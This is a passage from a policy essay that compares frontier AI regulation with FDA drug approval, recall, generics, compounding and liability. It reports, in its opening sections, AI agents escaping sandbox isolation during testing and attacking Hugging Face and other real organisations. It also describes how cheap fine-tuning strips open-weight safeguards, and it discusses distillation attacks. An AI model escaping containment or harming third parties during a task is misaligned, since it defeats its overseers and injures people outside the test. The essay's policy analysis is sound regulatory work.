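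This approach depends on the barriers between levels. OpenAI's agents were officially at a low level because each was supposed to be isolated, but they got out. A regulator would have to test the sandbox as thoroughly as the model. The regulator couldn't enforce levels for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can connect it to anything.

Neither approach would have covered the Hugging Face break-in if the regulator acted only at the point of sale, because the harm came while OpenAI was testing the agents. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but OpenAI wasn't releasing a model when it ran ExploitGym. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked "real people and organizations" during evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute. Requiring more testing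 could therefore increase the danger unless the regulator also set rules for how to test.

Drug law has dealt with this problem for decades by letting the FDA veto human trials as well as sales. Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation covers both, since the regulator's veto can apply to any stage that follows a test. The objection that a gate at the point of sale would have missed the break-in is correct, but it leaves out the FDA's power over trials.

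For AI, the equivalent would be a rule on development and internal use. Before running powerful agents, a developer would have to show how it would contain them, who would monitor them and what would make it stop running them. The draft SAFE AI Act would partly do this by requiring tests before companies use models internally. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as a response to the break-in. The bill's powers would be useful only if officials heard about an incident while it was still going on, which would require prompt reporting.

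The main objection to requiring permission for each test is speed. The FDA has 30 days to respond to a plan for a human trial, whereas the agents went from the first message on their message board to a full attack in about three days. Developers also run tests constantly, including tests meant to make models safer, and much of that work would stop if each test needed its own permission. A regulator would do better to approve a developer's standing rules for containment and monitoring, then inspect without notice to check whether the developer follows them. These rules would have to cover training too, because OpenAI's agents were already using message boards in May.

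Regulating internal use is the most urgent of these changes because it is the only one aimed at where the July attack began. It is harder to judge how much weight to give to approving models versus systems, but researchers could measure this. They could test ten models in each of ten simulated workplaces that differ in permissions and number of other agents, and count the harmful actions in each combination. If the same few models took most of the harmful actions in every workplace, approving models would be worthwhile. If the ranking of models changed between workplaces, as it did when Vaid's agents saw a teammate cheat, a regulator would learn more by inspecting the workplaces.

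## Recall after a model's weights have been copied

A regulator will sometimes approve a product and regret it, because tests miss abilities and agents do harm that nobody tested for. Drug regulators make this mistake too, but it is tolerable partly because they can recall most of the drug. Carpenter and Ezell note that the power to remove a drug from the market makes its approval reversible, at least in practice.

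### How a drug leaves the market

According to the FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions*, a company can recall a drug on its own initiative, at the FDA's request or, where the law allows, under an FDA order. The company carries out the recall, and the FDA checks that the company has told its customers and removed the product.

The FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* explains that how far a recall reaches depends on the danger. Class I recalls are for drugs with a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death, and they usually extend to patients. Class II recalls cover harm that is temporary or unlikely to be serious, and they usually stop at pharmacies. Class III recalls, for problems such as a minor labelling error, usually stop at wholesalers.

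Most recalls are Class II. The FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder* cites several common medicines, including the diabetes drug metformin, that contained too much of an impurity called nitrosamine. Patients can generally keep taking a drug during a Class II recall, because stopping may harm them more than the defect would.

Many drug recalls cover only certain batches, called lots. Each package carries a lot number, so a pharmacist or patient can check whether it is affected. A 2013 law also requires manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies to keep records that let them trace a package through the supply chain. If the drug itself is the problem, the FDA can withdraw its approval, normally after offering the company a hearing. Wholesalers then stop shipping the drug and pharmacies stop dispensing it. Patients finish what they have or throw it away, and anything left over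 eventually expires.

Distalgesic, a prescription painkiller that was unusually dangerous in an overdose, left the Irish market in January 2006. In *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital*, Corcoran, Reulbach and colleagues (2010) report that Irish pharmacies bought about 40 million tablets in 2005, 500,000 in 2006, about 2,000 in 2007 and none in 2008. Hospital visits for intentional overdoses involving the drug fell more slowly. Compared with 2003–2005, the rate was 72% lower in 2006, 84% lower in 2007 and 94% lower in 2008. Corcoran and colleagues think people still had tablets at home.

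Some of the harm moved to other drugs, as it did after the change to OxyContin. Overdoses involving similar prescription painkillers rose, but only by about a fifth as much as distalgesic overdoses fell. The method of withdrawal also mattered. Britain phased out the same drug over three years, and *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* found that prescriptions between 2005 and 2010 were 53% below the earlier trend, with a second sharp drop at the start of 2008.

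Nobody had to search Irish homes for the leftover tablets. Each tablet worked only once, and patients couldn't make more.

### Switching off a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it faster than any drug company can recall a drug, because customers hold no copies of it. OpenAI needed about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers after a government order, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

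Withdrawing a hosted model this quickly can also cause harm. Patients have a few weeks' supply of a withdrawn drug, which gives them time to see a doctor, but a hospital whose triage software runs on a hosted model would lose that software in the middle of a shift. A regulator could borrow recall classes from drug regulation. It might order an immediate shutdown if a model was helping people make weapons. For a lesser fault, it could have the provider block one function, or close the model to new customers and give existing ones 60 days to find a replacement. Because the provider controls every account, it could carry out such an order more precisely than a drug company can carry out a recall.

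### Copies that never run out

Recall does not work for open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast the GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

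Many of those downloads are probably repeats by the same automated systems, so there are fewer holders than downloads. That hardly matters for a recall, because even if one destroyed 99.9% of three million copies, anyone holding one of the remaining 3,000 could replace all the rest at almost no cost. In Ireland, by contrast, cutting sales of distalgesic by 99% nearly ended its use within a few years.

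Copied weights don't expire, although the danger from them may fade. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to criminals as the software's owners fix them, but instructions for growing a virus don't go out of date in the same way.

Cost gives some protection against misuse at first. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers and skilled staff, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect well-resourced groups to be the main source of misuse at the frontier. They add that one such group could strip out a model's safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves. The protection also fades as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance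 within a year.

A regulator that discovers a danger after a model's weights are published can still ask hosting sites to remove the model and cloud companies not to run it, which would deter casual users. It can also help protect the likely victims, for example by getting software companies to fix flaws or by requiring firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures can reduce the harm, but anyone determined to use the model can still get it.

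### Theft and imitation

Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that a provider can withdraw it, because somebody might steal the weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The thief's copy would keep working after the provider switched off its own.

A competitor can also reproduce part of a model without its weights. In "distillation", a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account, which a busy but honest customer might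 also send. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. It alleges that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that this made their own development significantly faster and cheaper.

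This is good evidence that large-scale imitation happens, but weaker evidence of how much it achieves. The accusers have commercial or national interests, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability passed from one model to another. Imitators still need a capable model of their own to train. They also see only the answers that the provider's safeguards let through, so general reasoning skill is probably easier to copy than detailed knowledge of weapons. Still, a regulator's order to withdraw a hosted model would not affect models already trained on its answers.

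### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Other developers catch up even without theft or imitation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how long this takes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives another, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
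|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. AISI measured the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In one of its newer tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older, and cost about half as much per run. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will match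 the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may be very small in some areas. In OpenAI's pre-release tests of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's closed frontier models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

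By most of these estimates, an ability that appears in a closed model will be in public weights within four to ten months. If an AI regulator took as long to review a hosted model as the FDA takes to review a drug, it might finish just as a comparable open-weight model came out, perhaps in a country where the regulator couldn't block it. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

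### What it is worth to wait

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model later, but can't take back weights it has published. Tse and colleagues call this asymmetry a defining feature of the problem. Because of it, publishing can be the wrong choice even when expected benefits are larger than expected harms.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of Alder, a hypothetical model. Every six months of public access would bring 10 units of benefit. There is a 10% chance that Alder has a hidden dangerous ability, in which case public access would also do 60 units of harm every six months. Assume for now that everyone will know after six months whether Alder is dangerous.

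If the developer publishes now, the expected value of each period is 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4, so the total for two periods is 8. If it waits, it gets nothing in the first period and publishes in the second only if Alder is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The developer could also host Alder for six months first. Fewer people would benefit, because nobody could adapt the model or run it privately, but filters and account checks would also limit the harm. Suppose the benefit is 7 and the possible harm is 40.

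| Choice | First six months | Second six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, if a recall were possible | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Publish now, with no recall | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Host first, then decide | 7 − 0.1 × 40 = 3 | 9 | 12 |

Publishing now would be the best choice if the developer could recall the weights. Without a recall, it is the worst choice, even though its expected value is still positive. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value". A regulator that made an ordinary benefit-risk judgment, as the FDA does, would ignore option value and approve publication.

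The result depends on what the developer learns in the meantime. If six months of waiting has less than an 80% chance of revealing the dangerous ability, the developer would do better to publish now. An 80% chance is hard to reach when nobody is using the model. Kelsey's delay over thalidomide worked because people in other countries were taking the drug. With these numbers, hosting the model first is better than publishing immediately as long as the hosted period has more than a 20% chance of revealing the danger.

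The example also assumes that Alder would add all of the harm. If a similar model were already public and 80% of the harm would happen anyway, Alder would add only 12 units instead of 60. Publishing now would then be worth 17.6, while waiting would still be worth 9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this added harm "marginal risk". Small increases build up more easily when publication is irreversible, because each published model permanently changes the baseline for judging the next one.

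### Ways to make publication safer

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 resembled the third choice. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the company first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a general system of this kind, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe.

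Staging helps only if the developer is prepared to stop. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. Z.ai's reviewers either missed this ability or judged it acceptable. A regulator with a veto might also have judged it acceptable, but it wouldn't have had a commercial reason to.

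A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Models trained on filtered data know much less about biological weapons, and some have resisted thousands of steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. But such training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the protection may depend on how hard it is for an attacker to find suitable data. A filtered model can also answer dangerous questions if somebody gives it the right textbook or scientific paper.

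Filtering seems to work best for whole scientific fields. It is less promising for hacking, because an attacker and a defender need much of the same knowledge.

Safeguards added after training are weaker. Developers have tried to make refusals hard to remove, much as Purdue made OxyContin hard to crush. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of these safeguards lasted only several hundred steps of further training when outside researchers attacked them. Tse and colleagues cite methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

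A regulator should test an open-weight model after a skilled team has tried to strip its safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. The regulator should also set a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the loss of recall

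Supporters of open weights can accept all of this and still favour publication. Hospitals can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. Speakers of less common languages can adapt one to their needs when a large developer never would, and safety researchers can examine a model's internal workings. The permanence that rules out a recall also protects users, because no company or government can suddenly take the model away from them.

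Open weights can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

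Both have a point, and which of them is right probably depends on the ability. In computer security, open weights give defenders a tool they can use immediately, and each software flaw they repair makes the model less dangerous. The main concern is timing, so a few months of hosted access before publication could be very useful. In biology, a hospital can't protect its patients from a new virus by downloading a model, and knowledge of how to make such a virus stays dangerous for years. The case for refusing publication is therefore strongest for models that could help people make biological weapons. Filtering the training data also works best for this kind of knowledge, so some developers may be able to publish their weights safely by leaving it out.

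## Responsibility for modified versions of open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model often change it. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and many other people adapt models for legitimate work in fields such as medicine or law. Nobody can withdraw these versions once they spread. A regulator that had approved the original model would have to decide whether its approval covered the modified versions, and courts would have to decide who pays if one harms someone. Drug law has faced both questions, because companies copy approved drugs and pharmacies mix variants of them.

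### How a generic borrows another drug's trials

When the patents on Journavx expire, a rival can sell its own suzetrigine tablets without repeating Vertex's trials. Under a 1984 law, a generic drug must have the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and nearly the same label. Its maker must also show bioequivalence, meaning that the generic delivers about the same amount of the drug to the body at about the same rate.

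A typical study needs only a few dozen healthy volunteers, who take the generic and the original drug at different times. Researchers measure each person's total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration in the blood, as *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes. They then divide the generic's average by the original's. The FDA usually requires the 90% confidence interval for this ratio to lie entirely between 80% and 125%.

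Suppose 24 volunteers take both products, and average exposure to the generic is 96% of exposure to the original. If one person's exposure typically varies by about 20% from dose to dose, the interval runs from 87% to 106% and the generic passes. If it varies by 40%, the same average gives an interval from 79% to 116%, and the generic fails. The second generic may be just as good a copy, but its maker hasn't proved it and would need more volunteers. (For drugs that vary this much, the FDA also accepts a different calculation.)

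Blood measurements can replace a trial in 2,191 patients because the generic contains the same molecule as the original drug. If the same amount reaches the blood at the same speed, the effect is unlikely to differ.

### Compounding and the 2012 meningitis outbreak

Some patients need a version of a drug that no company sells, such as a liquid for a child who can't swallow tablets. A compounding pharmacy can mix one without FDA approval. Traditionally, it mixes drugs for one patient at a time, with a doctor's prescription and under state supervision, so a mistake is unlikely to reach many people.

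The New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts operated under these lighter rules while producing drugs like a manufacturer. In 2012 it shipped more than 17,000 vials of a steroid, used mainly for back pain, from three lots contaminated with fungus. Nearly 14,000 people received injections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 people with meningitis or other infections, 64 of whom died.

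The FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006. But states were mainly responsible for regulating pharmacies, and conflicting court rulings had left the FDA's authority over compounding unclear. The company went bankrupt after the outbreak, so victims had to rely on a settlement of about $200 million, paid largely by its owners, insurers and business partners.

The Drug Quality and Security Act, which Congress passed in November 2013, lets a company register as an "outsourcing facility" if it wants to ship larger quantities of compounded drugs without prescriptions. The company must then follow manufacturing standards, report serious side effects and accept FDA inspections, though it doesn't have to run clinical trials. An ordinary compounding pharmacy still needs a prescription for each patient. Registration is voluntary, but a company that ships in bulk without it can lose its exemption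 from drug approval.

### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Someone who fine-tunes a model usually resembles a compounder more than a generic maker, because fine-tuning is meant to change how the model behaves. AI's closest equivalent to a generic is an unmodified open-weight model hosted by another company, but what customers get may differ from the model that was released. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta released. Eleven of the services gave measurably different answers. Providers sometimes compress a model to save money, or alter it in other ways, without telling users.

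A developer that modifies an open-weight model could argue that its version is safe because the original was. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a diagnostic tool that differs from a proven one only in its interface. The argument weakens as the two systems diverge, and fine-tuning can change a model in ways the developer didn't intend.

Earlier studies cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. Screening the data for dangerous material doesn't prevent this, because the examples are harmless. Safety can decline even when fine-tuning improves the model at its intended task. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports that a small model trained to summarise news in one sentence produced better summaries, but a measure of its safety loss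 in Korean rose by 4.5 points.

The safety of a fine-tuned medical model depends a lot on how the developer does the fine-tuning. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model and medical versions of it on high-risk medical questions. On one measure of unsafe answers, the original scored 1.6, a medical version called UltraMedical scored 61.2, and another scored 4.8.

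The choice of test matters too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning had made an UltraMedical model safer, while three other families of medical models became less safe. The two studies may have used different versions of UltraMedical, and controlling a robot is a different task from answering questions. Still, a regulator might have approved or banned UltraMedical depending on which study it relied on.

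This evidence is strong enough to justify rejecting automatic approval for derivative models. It doesn't show that most of them are dangerous, since many of the studies used small models and the effects ranged from severe to beneficial.

### Why there is no bioequivalence test for behaviour

Statistical methods for such a test already exist. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that researchers must decide in advance the largest difference they would still call "the same", then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough to show equivalence, because a very small study would rarely find one even if it existed.

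Suppose a regulator will accept a derivative of Alder, the hypothetical open-weight model from earlier, if testing shows that its rate of dangerous answers is at most one percentage point higher than Alder's. In a test with 1,000 requests per model, Alder gives dangerous answers to 2.0% and the derivative to 2.2%. The derivative fails because the 90% confidence interval for the increase, about −0.9 to +1.3 points, extends above the one-point limit. With the same rates and 10,000 requests per model, which software can send in an afternoon, the interval narrows to about −0.1 to +0.5 points and the derivative passes.

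Knowing what a pass would mean is harder, because the derivative has matched Alder only on the requests in the test. If they were all in English, the test could miss a decline in Korean. It could also miss an increase in ability, since a derivative that refuses as often as Alder may give far more useful help when somebody gets past the refusal. Biology explains why two blood measurements can stand in for a drug's effects throughout the body, but nobody has found a similarly short list for a model.

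The nearest thing in use is probably the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models. It lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had a full assessment. To do so, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a developer that meets this standard can skip outside evaluation.

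The code sensibly allows a new model to be weaker than the old one, since only an increase in danger matters. But it doesn't define "negligible", and two of its conditions depend on what the developer foresees or knows, though a start-up fine-tuning someone else's model may foresee very little.

In *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest a more general measure of change, based on comparing two models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. The alternative is a proxy, such as the amount of computation or data that went into the change. Comparing answers can show that two models differ, but a regulator would still have to work out whether the difference was dangerous.

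Approving a fine-tuning method in advance would be harder than approving one finished model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends fine-tuning and testing a model several times to estimate its safety reliably, because a single run can be misleading.

Researchers could find out whether a short test is good enough by running it on 200 derivatives of popular models, then having skilled teams examine all 200 thoroughly. If the teams found serious new dangers in almost none of the derivatives that had passed, a regulator could let similar derivatives rely on the original model's approval. Until somebody does this, a derivative that needs approval should have to undergo its own safety tests, though its developer could reuse the original's documentation.

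### When neither company has to pay

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that is often permanent. They sued the generic makers under state law for failing to warn them adequately. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. Federal law required a generic's label to match the original's, so the makers could not have added a stronger warning on their own. The Court held that this requirement overrode any state-law duty to add one.

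Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court had allowed a similar claim against the maker of a brand-name drug, which was free to strengthen its own warning. But most courts won't let patients who took a generic sue the brand-name company, because it didn't sell them the drug. A patient's chance of compensation could therefore depend on which version the pharmacist dispensed. In the *Mensing* majority opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas conceded that the distinction "makes little sense" from the patients' point of view.

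In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen their warnings before getting approval, but it dropped the proposal in 2018. By then the highest courts of California and Massachusetts had allowed some claims against brand-name companies over generics, so the gap in liability is narrower in those states.

Responsibility for an AI model can similarly go unclaimed when several companies are involved. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Alder on medical text, a second company hosts the result, and a clinic's chatbot then gives a patient dangerous advice. Alder's developer can say it never saw the medical version. The start-up can say it couldn't have known how fragile Alder's refusals were, and the host can say it only supplied computers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that an original developer can't predict every modification,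 so the excuse from Alder's developer has some merit.

Licences do little to settle who is responsible for a modified model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that widely used open-source licences, such as Apache and MIT, don't restrict what people do with a model. It proposes combining better documentation, rules on acceptable use and licences written for AI models. Such rules and licences could help a developer sue a company that ignored them, but would do little to deter an anonymous user abroad. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

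*Mensing* wouldn't protect the start-up today, because no federal law requires a derivative to match the original. An approval law could accidentally create that defence if it let derivatives rely on Alder's approval only while they kept Alder's safeguards unchanged. The start-up might then argue that the law had forbidden it to improve the safeguards. Congress could prevent this by stating that anyone may strengthen a safeguard without prior approval, as brand-name drug companies may strengthen a warning.

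### Who counts as the developer of a modified model

European law gives providers of general-purpose models duties but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) says a modifier should become one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). An indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

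A new provider's duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data, normally cover only the modification. If the original model was in the highest risk class, though, the new provider takes on the full duties for that class, including evaluating the model and reducing its risks. The guidelines aren't binding. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects people who modify models to become providers only in exceptional cases.

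Someone can also acquire duties by changing a model's use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose modification creates a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, may become that system's provider. This doesn't depend on how much computation the modification takes, so it could cover one that takes little computation but has serious consequences.

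Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes a broader approach in a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Anyone who fine-tunes a model would count as the developer of the fine-tuned version, however little computation they used, but most fine-tuners would have no new duties. Only companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have to publish a safety framework. Developers of models for children, or of services that minors might use and that have at least 25 million monthly users, would have to publish a description of how their model should behave.

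Ball's draft would have courts consider how the model was distributed and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct the system that caused the harm. Alder's developer would usually lack that control over a stranger's copy. The draft creates no presumption either way, so a court could still find the developer negligent for publishing weights whose safeguards were easy to remove.

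American state laws on frontier AI mostly don't cover fine-tuners. New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California's SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). SB 53 covers a developer only if it uses that much computation itself. According to CSIS, California's earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered some models that cost at least $10 million to fine-tune. The frontier laws don't specify who must compensate a victim, so ordinary negligence and product-liability law applies, but few precedents involve modified models.

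### Testing the one-third rule

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, so a third of the computation means about a third as much text. Suppose Alder's developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train it on 20 trillion tokens. A modification would have to use about 6.7 trillion tokens to cross the one-third threshold.

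A hobbyist removes Alder's refusals by fine-tuning it five times over on 100 examples of 500 tokens each. That is 250,000 tokens, about 27 million times too few. The number of examples is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo protections designed to resist tampering.

| Change to Alder | Share of original computation | One-third rule | Ball's draft | California's SB 53 |
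|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist removes its refusals | About 0.000001% | Not a provider | Developer, probably without new duties | Not covered |
| A start-up adds 200 million tokens of medical text | 0.001% | Not a provider | Developer, probably without new duties | Not covered |
| A laboratory adds 8 trillion tokens in European languages | 40% | Provider | Developer, with publication duties if it is large enough | Not covered, since it used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations itself |

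The rule covers the laboratory, whose change may be harmless, but not the hobbyist, whose change is the most dangerous. The effect of a change depends on which weights change and in what direction, so its size is not a reliable guide either. In another experiment in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuning raised the Korean measure by 14.1 points, while random changes of the same size had no detectable effect.

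The rule also sets a fallback threshold for modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took. For a model in the highest risk class, the fallback is a third of 10²⁵ operations. For Alder, that is a twentieth of the normal threshold, so modifiers who lack this information oddly face a stricter test than those who have it.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its computation-based criterion and calls it forward-looking. Exempting most fine-tuners is defensible because they are numerous, many have little money, and a hobbyist who wants to remove safeguards is unlikely to file the paperwork. A computation rule is also easy to apply before anyone has tested the modified model. Although such a rule is a tolerable way to decide who must document a large training run, it is poorly suited to deciding whose model needs a safety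 test.

Compensation law may cover some of what the rule misses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that companies deploying modified models will be liable under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which could exclude a hobbyist who gives a model away. A small company may also be unable to pay the people it harms, as victims of the New England Compounding Center found.

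The 2013 compounding law suggests basing duties on how a modified model is distributed and used, which is a better dividing line than computation. A fine-tuner who uses a model privately could have no new duties. Anyone who publishes a derivative could have to name the original and describe the change. A company that sells a derivative to many customers, or for a dangerous use, would have to test the derivative's safeguards and report serious harm, however little computation the fine-tuning took. The medical start-up would then have to run tests that might reveal that fine-tuning had weakened its model's refusals.

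The hobbyist could still ignore all of this, and one copy in the wrong hands might be enough to cause a disaster. The duty to prevent that has to fall on the original developer before it publishes the weights. Williams and colleagues likewise expect that governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks from later modifications. They would regulate fine-tuners directly only where fine-tuners can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

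## Consent and harm to people who never used the product

A patient offered Journavx can read about its risks, discuss them with a doctor and refuse the drug. The person who stands to benefit from the pill is also the one most likely to suffer its side effects. If a stranger uses a modified copy of Alder to hurt someone, the victim never had a chance to refuse the risk and may have gained nothing from the model.

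### What a patient's consent does

American law requires consent in both research and ordinary treatment. The 1962 drug law made researchers obtain it from most trial volunteers, partly because many Americans who took thalidomide had not known it was experimental. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would want to know about. To give informed consent, a patient must therefore understand the main risks and alternatives and be free to refuse.

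Consent matters most when the side effects are severe. The chemotherapy drug cisplatin can permanently damage hearing, nerves and kidneys. But most men with advanced testicular cancer died of it before doctors started using cisplatin in the 1970s, and most now survive. The FDA can approve such a drug because the benefits outweigh the harms for patients as a group, and each patient can then decide whether to accept the risks. The cyclist Lance Armstrong, for instance, chose a combination of drugs that left out bleomycin, which can scar the lungs.

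Suppose a disease will kill 300 of 1,000 patients, and a drug would cure them all but kill ten through side effects. Each patient's chance of dying falls from 30% to 1%, so nearly everyone would take it. Now suppose an AI product saves 300 of its 1,000 users and kills ten strangers. The net gain is 290 lives in both cases, but the ten strangers had no chance of benefiting, so the risk was not a good bet for them. A regulator that only added up the totals would treat the two cases the same.

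Some AI harm fits the medical pattern. A user who follows a chatbot's bad health advice is harmed by their own use of the product, and a warning might have helped. But Carpenter and Ezell describe the risks of frontier models as "highly diffusive and contagious". Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test when the agents broke in. Carpenter and Ezell also think international agreement on rules would matter more for AI than it does for drugs.

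### Drugs that harm other people

Some drugs also harm people who never took them, which weakens the contrast between medicine and AI. Antibiotics give resistant bacteria an advantage, and those bacteria can infect other people. Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019*, estimated that resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019.

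The FDA has struggled for decades with drugs that may harm people who never used them. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe this history in *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017). In 1977 the agency announced that it would withdraw its approval of penicillin and tetracycline for livestock production, but it could not find conclusive evidence that the practice endangered people. In 2003 it decided that it still lacked full proof of harm but could not call the practice safe either, so it told makers of new antibiotics for animals to show a "reasonable certainty of no harm to human health".

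For human antibiotics, the FDA mostly relied on warnings. Each label includes, at least four times, an instruction to prescribe the drug only when a bacterial infection is strongly suspected. Following it requires doctors to weigh the interests of strangers against those of their own patient, which is hard to achieve with a label.

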